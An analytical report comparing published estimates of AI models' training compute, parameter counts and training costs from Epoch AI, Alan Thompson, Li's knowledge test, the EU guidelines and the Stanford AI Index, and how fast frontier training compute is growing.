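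To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation. The Commission leaves this repeated work out of its count. Epoch has separate columns for utilization with and without it, and prefers the one without. A developer who calculated compute from the chips' measured activity would get a higher total, because that activity includes the repeated work.

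| Compute used for | Epoch AI | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Training the base model | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Left out | Included, with discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Optional |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Apparently left out | Optional |
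| Failed experiments | Left out | Optional |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out where possible | Optional |

The Commission expects developers' estimates to be accurate within 30 percent. That is far stricter than even Epoch's best category, but developers have their own records. Outsiders using the hardware method often couldn't meet the standard. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model takes 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train, and the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization to get about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch's default utilization of 30 percent would give 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 40 percent less.

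Token counts can cause much larger errors. Another model among the Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A tracker that recorded only the size of the dataset would underestimate the model's compute by a factor of 164.

Small differences in definition can also matter for a model near a legal threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro based on active parameters, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just below the EU's threshold. If DeepSeek used a further 4 percent of compute to generate private synthetic data, the model would exceed the threshold under the Commission's rules but not under Epoch's.

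## How far apart are the estimates for the same model?

Published estimates of size nearly agree for some closed models and differ more than tenfold for others. The table gives estimates for ten well-known models, in trillions of parameters. Thompson's figures are from his free *Models Table*. Li's are from two versions of his test of obscure facts, the original from April 2026 and a revision from that summer. His 90 percent intervals are in brackets.

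| Model | Thompson | Li, April | Li, revised | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 | 0.67 (0.22–2.0) | 0.62 (0.19–2.0)* | 1.8, from a leak |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.72 (0.24–2.1) | 0.39 (0.12–1.2)* | – |
| o1 | 0.2 | 3.5 (1.2–10.3) | 1.3 (0.4–4.1)* | 0.2, from Ege Erdil of Epoch |
| o3 | 0.6 | 3.0 (1.0–8.9) | 2.1 (0.65–6.7) | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 4.1 (1.4–12.1) | 2.0 (0.61–6.3) | 1.3, from Li's critics |
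| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 1.4 (0.48–4.2) | 0.2 (0.07–0.67)* | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 1.2 (0.39–3.4) | 3.0 (0.94–9.6) | – |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 2.1 (0.72–6.3) | 2.1 (0.64–6.6) | 3, from xAI |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 3.2 (1.1–9.4) | 2.0 (0.62–6.3) | 3, from xAI |

Li's revised paper gives only test scores for the four models with an asterisk. Their sizes here come from putting those scores into his new line, score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242. For example, o1 scored 73.6 percent, which gives 10^((0.736 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159), or about 1,280 billion parameters.

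The table has no column for Epoch AI because its main estimates for closed models are of training compute. Comparing those with a model's size requires knowing the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. Erdil's figure for o1 is an estimate of size, so it can go in the table.

### Estimates that a disclosure has checked

xAI is the only developer in the table that has given a size for its models. In November 2025, its chief executive disclosed sizes of 3 trillion parameters each for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and 6 trillion for Grok 5. Thompson says he had listed 3 trillion for Grok 3 since February 2025 and for Grok 4 since July.

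Thompson estimated the Grok 3 figure by comparing the model's performance with that of GPT-4 and its rivals, and considering how large a model xAI could train on its Colossus cluster, which had more than 100,000 H100s. For Grok 4, he relied on xAI's statements that it was an upgrade of an existing model. An exact match must be partly luck, because his margin of error is about 50 percent in either direction.

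Thompson concludes that the match supports his use of prices, training hardware and comparisons with open models. But we can't tell from one correct estimate which of those clues was useful. A full record would include every estimate that could be checked against a later disclosure, even the wrong ones. Thompson works through only the Grok family.

Li's test did reasonably well on the same models. The April version estimated 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 3.2 trillion for Grok 4. The revision estimates 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, both about a third too low, which is roughly the test's typical error on open models. All four intervals contain the true figure, but they are so wide that they would contain almost any figure from 1.1 to 6.3 trillion. The two sources also roughly agree on a later model, Grok 4.2. Thompson lists 500 billion parameters, and Li gives 689 billion for what appears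 to be the same model under the name Grok-4.20.

A few Chinese models provide another check, apparently by accident. Li treats their sizes as unknown, but the *Models Table* lists figures that are too exact to be guesses and probably come from the developers.

| Model | Probable true size | Li, revised | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,020 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 times too high |
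| StepFun Step 3.7 Flash | 198 billion | 471 billion | 2.4 times too high |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 295 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.7 times too high |

The true size of Tencent's model is below Li's interval. Three models are too few to measure how often that happens, but Li didn't use them to fit his line, so they are a fairer test than most.

### Do Thompson and Li really agree?

Thompson argues that his estimates and Li's converge on recent frontier models, and cites four rows, for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. He labels his own figures for the two Grok models "disclosed", so those rows compare Li's test with xAI's statement. Only the rows for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 compare Thompson's estimates with Li's.

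For Claude Opus 4.6, Thompson lists about 5 trillion parameters against Li's 5.3 trillion and calls it a match. The 5.3 trillion is for the model when it reasons before answering. According to *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, the same method gave 2.4 trillion for the same model without reasoning. Li's revision then cut the higher figure to 1.6 trillion, with an interval that ends at 5.1 trillion, so Thompson's 5 trillion only just fits. (Thompson last updated his page in June, apparently before the revision.)

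The four rows are also a selection. Thompson reproduces 30 of Li's April estimates, and 22 of those models appear under the same name in his free table. His figure falls inside Li's 90 percent interval for 15 of the 22 and below it for the other seven. If Thompson's sizes were right and Li's intervals were sound, about 20 should fall inside.

| Model | Thompson | Li, April | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
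| GPT-4 Turbo | 70 billion | 630 billion | 211 billion to 1.9 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 720 billion | 241 billion to 2.1 trillion |
| o1 | 200 billion | 3.5 trillion | 1.2 to 10.3 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 300 billion | 2.2 trillion | 719 billion to 6.4 trillion |
| o3 | 600 billion | 3.0 trillion | 1.0 to 8.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 trillion | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 28.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 478 billion to 4.2 trillion |

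Six of the seven are OpenAI models that Thompson lists as much smaller than Li does. If each of Thompson's figures could be off by a factor of two, as he allows, only GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and GPT-4.1 would still be impossible to reconcile.

Fifteen out of 22 is weak evidence of agreement because the intervals are so wide. A guess of "3 trillion" for every model would have fallen inside 16 of them. Choosing that number took hindsight, but no knowledge of any particular model. The two sources differ by a median factor of about 2.4, and they are within a factor of two of each other for nine models.

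Agreement is worse after Li's revision. Thompson's figures are now inside the interval for 10 of the same 22 models. Four of the twelve misses are Claude models, for which Li's revised figures are best read as lower limits, so those misses are weaker evidence of disagreement. Without any of the Claude models, Thompson's figures are inside the interval for 8 of 16.

Thompson's reply that the test measures stored knowledge could explain some of these gaps. A closed model trained on richer data might store more facts per parameter than the open models Li used for comparison, and Li also calls his results "effective knowledge capacity". But if the test measures something other than size, a similar number for Opus 4.6 doesn't confirm Thompson's estimate of its size either.

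His o1 example doesn't fit the explanation either. He says the results for GPT-4 and o1 fall below widely reported figures. That is true of GPT-4, but Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion for o1 is far above Thompson's own 200 billion.

Thompson also has a commercial interest in whether the methods agree, because agreement raises the confidence grades in the table he sells. Only his customers can see whether he lowered the grade for o1.

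### Models that should be the same size

Pairs of models with the same number of parameters are useful here even if that number is unknown, because a good method should estimate the same size for both. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are one such pair, according to xAI. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are very likely another, since Li reports that Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4. GPT-4o and o1 are probably a third, because Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further.

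| Pair | Thompson | Li, April | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 and 3 trillion | 2.1 and 3.2 trillion | 2.1 and 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6 and 5 trillion | 1.4 and 3.2 trillion | 0.2 and 0.85 trillion |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.2 and 0.2 trillion | 0.72 and 3.5 trillion | 0.39 and 1.3 trillion |

**GPT-4o and o1.** Li's revised figure for o1 is more than three times his figure for GPT-4o. Refusals explain part of the gap, because they lower a model's score on the revised test. On the fifth of Li's seven tiers, GPT-4o scored 56 percent and answered only 2 percent of questions wrongly, so it must have declined most of the rest. o1 scored 77 percent there and declined much less often.

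Reasoning before answering also helps some models recall facts. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, is 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. This twelvefold difference for the same set of parameters is much larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

So o1's high score doesn't rule out a size of a few hundred billion parameters. The best evidence is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another open model in Li's results, which has 284 billion parameters and scored 74.8 percent without reasoning, slightly above o1. It is an outlier, since Li's line would estimate its size at 1.5 trillion parameters, but it shows that a model not much larger than Thompson's figure for o1 can match o1's score.

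Li's revised estimate of 390 billion parameters for GPT-4o is just within Erdil's margin of error for o1, whose upper limit is 400 billion. If o1 and GPT-4o are the same size, that size is most plausibly a few hundred billion parameters, and the original estimate of 3.5 trillion is much too high.

**Claude Opus 4.** Li's estimate fell from 1.4 trillion to 0.2 trillion when he stopped penalizing wrong answers. The penalty had favored Claude models over their rivals because Claude models seldom guess. Without reasoning, Opus 4 scored 14 percent on the fifth tier, gave wrong answers only 1 percent of the time, and declined to answer nearly all the other questions. The 0.2 trillion estimate comes from the version with reasoning, which scored better, but it is still a lower limit and too low to be of much use.

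The scoring rule also has a large effect on the estimates for other Claude models. Li's estimate for Opus 4.7 without reasoning rises from 538 billion parameters with no penalty to 1.5 trillion with the heaviest penalty he tried. His estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

Li also compared the mistakes that models make. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both got nine of the rarer questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer to eight of them. Unrelated models almost never do that. This supports Anthropic's description and makes it hard to see why Thompson lists 6 trillion parameters for one and 5 trillion for the other. He may have revised his estimate between the two releases without updating the older entry. He lists 5 trillion for every later Opus model, so that is probably closer to his current estimate for Opus 4 too.

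### Where Thompson's figures look too low

Li's estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.2 trillion to 3.0 trillion parameters when he dropped the penalty for wrong answers, while his estimate for Claude fell. The increase came from Gemini's tendency to guess. It declined almost no questions on the sixth tier, answering 58 percent correctly and 41 percent incorrectly. Thompson lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at only 400 billion parameters.

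Open models of about that size scored much lower on Li's knowledge test. Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, scored 64.3 percent, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 64.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 percent, higher than every open model in Li's results, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is four times the size that Thompson gives for Gemini.

The comparison may slightly inflate the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sixth tier consists of questions that a later Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered correctly and a large open model didn't. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of his size estimates for this reason, but he keeps Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google may have trained on similar text. The effect can't be large, because the estimate would still be about 2.4 trillion if Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored only as well as o3 on that tier. Google hasn't disclosed the size, but 400 billion looks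 too low.

GPT-4 Turbo is an even clearer case, because Thompson lists it at 70 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of his figure for GPT-4, yet it scored higher than GPT-4 on Li's test (72.2 percent against 68.6 percent). The best score by an open model with 80 billion parameters or fewer was 57.2 percent. For Thompson's figure to be right, OpenAI must have had a method in 2023 for packing far more facts into a small model than any open developer has managed since.

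The evidence on o3 is more mixed. o3 scored higher than every open model in the test except DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on, which suggests it may have more than the 600 billion parameters Thompson estimates. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within about two points of o3's score with less than half that many parameters, so 600 billion is possible.

### GPT-4 and one leaked report

Thompson and Li give unusually similar parameter counts for GPT-4, but neither figure is a new estimate. Thompson lists 1.76 trillion. Li lists 1.8 trillion, though he leaves the parameter count blank for nearly every other closed model. Thompson traces the widely reported figures to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, and OpenAI has never confirmed them.

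Epoch AI similarly estimated GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reporting on the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch doesn't name the report, but leaks about GPT-4's size and its training circulated together, so the compute figure and the parameter count probably have the same origin. If the report was wrong, both figures could be wrong and still look consistent with each other.

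Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, a label for which the top of the range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. A chart that plots GPT-4 as a point without that range makes the figure look far more certain than Epoch considers it.

Thompson's *Models Table* lists GPT-4 at the leaked size of 1,760 billion parameters. It gives the same figure for an experimental OpenAI model called GPT-4 MathMix and for Microsoft's SpreadsheetLLM, a method for reading spreadsheets.

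Li's test is the only independent evidence among these. It puts GPT-4 at 0.62 trillion parameters, about a third of the leaked size, but the interval extends to 2.0 trillion, and GPT-4 declined about a quarter of the questions on the fifth tier, which lowers its score. The result is therefore compatible with the leak but doesn't confirm it, because it is also compatible with a model of 0.3 trillion parameters.

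### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

Thompson estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has 4.5 trillion parameters and that GPT-5, released that August, has 3 trillion. The smaller size of GPT-5 suggests that a new flagship doesn't always take more compute than the last.

Thompson's figure for GPT-5 has some support. Li's two versions give 4.1 and 2.0 trillion, and the critics' correction in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* gives 1.3 trillion, with a wide interval of 0.23 to 7.6 trillion. Li has no result for GPT-4.5, so the comparison between the two models depends on a GPT-4.5 figure that only Thompson supplies.

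Even if both sizes are right, they aren't enough to determine which model took more compute. If both models use the same share of their parameters for each token, GPT-5 would need 1.5 times as many training tokens to match GPT-4.5's compute. If reinforcement learning also added a fifth to GPT-5's compute, as Epoch estimates it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and nothing to GPT-4.5's, GPT-5 would need only 1.25 times as many. Either ratio is quite possible for a model that came out six months later. A difference in active parameters could also reverse the ranking, and Thompson's free table doesn't list active parameter counts.

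Benchmark scores are little help in judging whether GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 used more compute. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4.5 doesn't, so an estimate based on scores would be too high for GPT-5, as it would for o1. Trackers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence about OpenAI's chips and training methods. The difference between the two models could easily be smaller than the error in estimating either. Even estimates that Epoch labels Confident, its best rating, can be off by a factor of three, so two such estimates that differ by a factor of 1.5 don't show which model used more.

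GPT-4o shows how an error in estimated size carries over to estimated compute. Thompson lists the model at 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. If it used every parameter on every token, the usual formula would give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the same number of tokens, Li's revised size gives 4.7 × 10²⁵ and his April size gives 8.6 × 10²⁵. If GPT-4o is a mixture of experts, all three compute figures are too high.

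The same problem affects the models that followed GPT-5. Thompson repeats the figure of 3 trillion parameters for them, while Li's revised estimates are 634 billion for GPT-5.1, 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. Differences in how often the models decline to answer could explain some of that spread, but probably not the sevenfold gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

Li's comparison of mistakes also suggests that these are separate models. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a rare fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56 percent of the time. The rate was below 10 percent between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and at each later step up to GPT-5.4, which is about what Li finds for models from different companies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each step had only 11 to 48 facts that both models got wrong. If he is right, OpenAI retrained or heavily changed its base model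 several times in a year, and a tracker that copies GPT-5's size or compute into the entries for its successors could be badly wrong about all of them.

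## Why do training cost figures for the same model differ?

In the 2024 AI Index, Stanford HAI put the cost of the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. A few weeks later, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put it at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. The two sets of figures therefore differ even on which model cost more.

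Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the cost estimates for the AI Index and also worked on the later paper, which was funded by a grant from the Index. The main change was how they priced an hour of a chip's time. For the Index, they used the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider. For the paper, they preferred to estimate how much value the chips lost during the training run, and then added the cost of electricity.

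### Three ways to price a training run

The rental method needs only two numbers:

rental cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

The team took prices from old Amazon, Microsoft and Google price lists, using the rate for customers who commit to three years. Cloud providers charge more for shorter rentals, but Cottier and colleagues asked for quotes and found that large customers can negotiate prices well below the list price. The method also assumes that the developer rented its chips, even if it owned them. For both reasons, the method probably overstates the cost of the largest models.

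Amortized cost charges a training run for the part of the hardware's value that it used up:

amortized cost = value of each chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + electricity

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours to chip-years. 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value as better ones come out. The electricity cost is chip-hours times average power (including servers and cooling) times the price per kilowatt-hour.

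Full development cost adds experiments, failed runs and staff:

development cost = amortized cost × 2.2 + contributors × share of their time × yearly pay × years

The factor of 2.2 comes from a handful of cases and is the middle of a range from 1.2 to 4. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, estimated that the whole project cost about twice as much as its largest run.

Meta published the chip-hours used to train Llama 2-70B, 1,720,320 on Nvidia A100s, so cost figures for the model can be compared per chip-hour. Stanford HAI gives a cost of $3.93 million, or $2.29 per chip-hour. Epoch AI gives $1.10 million, or $0.64 per chip-hour.

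| Method | Calculation for Llama 2-70B | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | 1,720,320 × $2.29 | $3.9 million |
| Amortized hardware and electricity | 1,720,320 × $0.64 | $1.1 million |
| Full development | $1.1 million × 2.2 + 68 × 20% × $330,000 × 0.5 | $4.7 million |

The prices in the 2024 paper roughly reproduce the 64 cents. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, and the rest of the server and the network bring that to about $30,600. By March 2023, roughly when the run would have started, the value had fallen to about $13,400. The run took 196 chip-years, so it used up $13,400 × 196 × 0.32, or $840,000, of hardware value. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $80,000. The total is about a sixth below Epoch's figure, perhaps because Meta used a version of the A100 with more memory.

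The full development figure is only an illustration. The Llama 2 paper lists 68 authors. For their share of time spent on the model (20 percent) and yearly pay ($330,000), the figure uses typical values that Cottier and colleagues assume for other models. The six-month duration is a guess, and if the work took a year, the total would be $6.9 million.

None of these figures is the price of buying the hardware. The 1,000 chips Epoch lists for this run would have cost about $31 million new, but Meta could use them for other models afterwards.

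Cottier and colleagues found only two models with both a reported cost and enough detail to check their estimates. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million, so both are too low. BLOOM, an open model from a publicly funded project, had a budget of €3 million, and its final run used 37 percent of the project's energy. That suggests the run cost about $1.2 million, which is between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. The rental estimate is closer for OPT-175B and the amortized estimate is closer for BLOOM, so these two cases don't show which method is more accurate.

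### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

GPT-4's rental cost is about twice its amortized cost, which is typical. For Gemini Ultra the ratio is more than six to one, because Google trained it on TPUs, chips that Google designed itself. The rental estimate uses what Google charges outside customers, while the amortized estimate uses what the chips probably cost Google.

Nobody outside Google knew what a TPU cost, since Google had never sold one when Cottier and colleagues wrote their paper. They estimated about $5,000 per chip by averaging a low figure and a high one. For the TPU v4, the low figure was $2,203, an estimate of the manufacturing cost, and the high one was $12,119, the price of an Nvidia chip with similar performance. Using the low figure would reduce Gemini Ultra's amortized cost from $30 million to roughly $13 million. Using the high one would raise it to about $70 million, well above GPT-4's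 $40 million.

The amortized method doesn't reliably show whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra cost more to train, because the ranges for the two models overlap. The paper's 90 percent intervals run from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on ordinary AI chips and from 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. That gives $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra.

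OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. That is higher than both estimates, but he may have included more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized hardware cost alone was $90 million over GPT-4's whole development. Across the four models whose development costs they studied, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total and staff 29 to 49 percent. A hardware share in that range would put GPT-4's full development cost at roughly $140 million to $190 million.

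| Figure for GPT-4 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $40 million | Hardware value used up by the final run, plus electricity |
| $78 million | Renting the chips for the final run |
| $90 million | Hardware value used up over the whole development |
| Over $100 million | Altman's figure, with no stated definition |
| About $140–190 million | Whole development, including staff |
| $800 million | Buying the hardware |

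Like Epoch's compute figure for GPT-4, the estimates in the table depend on secondhand reports.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This covers pre-training ($5.328 million) and the shorter stages after it, but DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

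The chip-hours DeepSeek reported are plausible, though many people doubted the number. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilization of only 23 percent, so if anything the run was longer than one would expect. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general cost model and gets 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10 percent fewer than DeepSeek reported. Its dollar figure is just $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

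*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. It reasonably rejected the $6 million headline figure as a total cost, but the $1.6 billion isn't the cost of DeepSeek-V3 either. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and they were used for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The DeepSeek-V3 training run used 2,048 chips for less than two months, or about 0.6 percent of what 50,000 chips could do in a year.

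The two figures are compatible. If 50,000 chips cost $1.6 billion, each cost $32,000 on average, including its share of the server. The run took 318 chip-years. If the chips are treated as new, the amortized method gives a hardware cost of $32,000 × 318 × 0.32, or about $3.3 million, before electricity. Someone who accepts the $1.6 billion figure can therefore still conclude that the final run cost less than DeepSeek said.

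News coverage often missed this distinction. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* used the server estimate to challenge the $6 million figure. It also gave the estimate as $1.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion, either by mistake or because Patel and colleagues later revised it.

The cost of developing DeepSeek-V3 lies in between. Multiplying the $5.576 million chip rental figure for the final run by 1.2 to 4 to include experiments gives about $7 million to $22 million. DeepSeek also had about 150 employees, and at an average of just $37,000 each, a year's pay would equal that rental figure. Not all employees worked on this model, but a total in the tens of millions of dollars seems likely.

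DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that caused most of the excitement in January 2025, was made by training DeepSeek-V3 further. Epoch AI estimates that this additional training cost about $1 million, but DeepSeek hadn't published the batch size, and assuming a different one could halve the estimate.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is comparable to the AI Index's $78 million for GPT-4, since both are rental costs for a final training run. On that basis, DeepSeek-V3 cost about a fourteenth as much. Comparing $5.6 million with Altman's figure, or with a company's yearly spending, exaggerates the difference.

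### What the trackers publish now

The 2025 AI Index again used rental prices to estimate training costs, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*. The claim in that headline depends on this method, because Google didn't have to pay the rental price for its own chips. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reproduces the Index's figures, including $79 million for GPT-4, $107 million for xAI's Grok-2, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Gemini Ultra.

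The first two are slightly higher than in 2024, probably because of inflation. Some other estimates fell, from $930 to $670 for the original transformer and from $3.93 million to $3 million for Llama 2-70B (though the $3 million figure may just be missing its decimals). This affects comparisons between models. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent* highlights Meta's 57-fold jump from $3 million to $170 million. With the 2024 estimate for Llama 2-70B, it would be 43-fold.

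The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 edition has no section on training costs. It estimates carbon emissions from training instead, with 5,184 tons for GPT-4, 597 for DeepSeek-V3 and 72,816 for Grok 4. These figures can't substitute for cost estimates, because they also depend on how clean the electricity was. The economy chapter covers spending by whole companies, such as Google's capital expenditure of more than $150 billion in 2025, which pays for much more than training.

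Epoch AI uses the amortized method for its database and gives costs in 2023 dollars. Only 225 of its 3,731 models, or 6 percent, have a cost estimate, because estimating cost requires more information than estimating compute, including the type of chip and when the developer used it. In 2024, the AI Index likewise had enough data for only 48 of the 138 large models that qualified. As with compute figures, the models that have a cost estimate aren't a random sample, so an average from either source can mislead.

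Other trackers also publish costs. The title of Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* matches Epoch's method. Thompson's paid table probably uses rental prices, since its cost estimates depend on an hourly rate. *AI's Never Just One Thing* charts estimates for open and specialised models, with a different symbol for each level of confidence.

Chip-hours are often more useful than dollars, since readers can apply the same price to every model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 chip-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million H200 chip-hours for Apertus-70B, without a dollar cost for either. At $2 an hour, the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million. The same source gives $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, but that covers only a three-week stage of reinforcement learning and excludes all earlier pre-training, which included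 a further 7.5 trillion tokens.

The choice of method affects trends much less than individual cost figures. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold per year from 2016 with the amortized method and 2.5-fold with rental prices, a difference well within the margin of error. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs raised the amortized rate to about 3-fold per year, so the uncertain price of those chips affects the trend more than the choice of method does.

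## How fast is training compute growing?

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year for most of the past decade, doubling every five to six months. Nearly all the published growth rates come from Epoch AI's database, but they range from about 3 to almost 10 times a year, mainly because they cover different groups of models and different periods.

Epoch measures growth by plotting each model's training compute against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fitting a line. Steady growth appears as a straight line on this scale. If the line rises by b powers of ten a year, compute is multiplied by 10ᵇ each year and doubles every 3.61 ÷ b months. A rise of 0.7 a year means fivefold annual growth and a doubling time of 5.2 months. In some analyses, Epoch lets the line bend once and reports the slope after the bend.

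The current headline rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The sample is the top five models by compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (May 2024) has the most detailed comparison, applying several definitions to the same data.

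In an outside analysis, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues fitted their own exponential curves and found that frontier training compute doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. They probably used Epoch's estimates, since no other tracker publishes such a long series. If so, their result confirms Epoch's curve fitting but not its data. In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI says training compute has risen by several orders of magnitude but gives no yearly rate.

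| Source | Models | Period | Fit | Growth per year (80 or 90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | One rate | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Notable | Since 2010 | One rate | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | One rate | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier (top 10) | 2018 to May 2024 | After a bend | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
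| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | One rate | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | After a bend | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | One rate | 5× (4–6) | 5.2 months |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Frontier | 2010 to 2024 | One rate | 4–5.3× | 5–6 months |

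### How the sample changes the rate

Compounded over ten years, the growth rate for notable models (4.1 times a year) multiplies training compute by about 1.3 million, while the rate for frontier models (5.3 times a year) multiplies it by about 17 million.

Epoch AI tried sampling every number of top models from 5 to 20, and its estimate of the growth rate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. The estimate falls from 5.3 to 3.7 times a year (a doubling time of 6.4 months) if the 2024 data is filtered with Epoch's 2022 rule, which picked out models well above the average compute of their two-year period.

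The estimated growth rate also depends on the period measured, because frontier growth slowed around 2018. Up to June 2020, frontier training compute grew by a factor of 6.9 a year, doubling every 4.3 months. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until training runs reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

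Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems, greatly changes the estimated growth rate after 2018. Both used far more compute than any other model of their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch leaves them out and estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Including them lowers that to 3.3 (doubling every 7.0 months), because the later part of the trend line starts from a higher point. They barely change the rate for 2010 to 2024 as a whole, since they fall near the middle of that period.

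Training compute grew fastest for language models, at 9.5 times a year, because they started small and caught up with the largest models in other fields around 2020. Using that rate to predict frontier compute would greatly overestimate it. Over five years, it multiplies compute by 77,000, compared with about 3,100 at the rate for the top language models since mid-2020. Estimates from very small samples are even less reliable. OpenAI's main GPT models alone give a rate of 10.9 times a year (doubling every 3.5 months), but there are only five of them, and the interval runs from 4 to 63 times a year.

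Fine-tuned models can lower the estimated growth rate, because Epoch includes the base model's compute in each fine-tuned model's total. Suppose developers release one base model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, and someone releases a fine-tuned version of each a year later. Over three years, the base models alone give a growth rate of 5x a year. Adding the two fine-tuned versions released in that time lowers the fitted rate to 3.6x a year.

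The effect is smaller at the frontier, where a model with a year-old amount of compute is less likely to make the top ten. Epoch AI dropped fine-tuned models from a later analysis of 63 frontier models released since 2018 and found that training compute grew 4.2 times a year. Its 2024 analysis found the same rate and doesn't mention dropping them.

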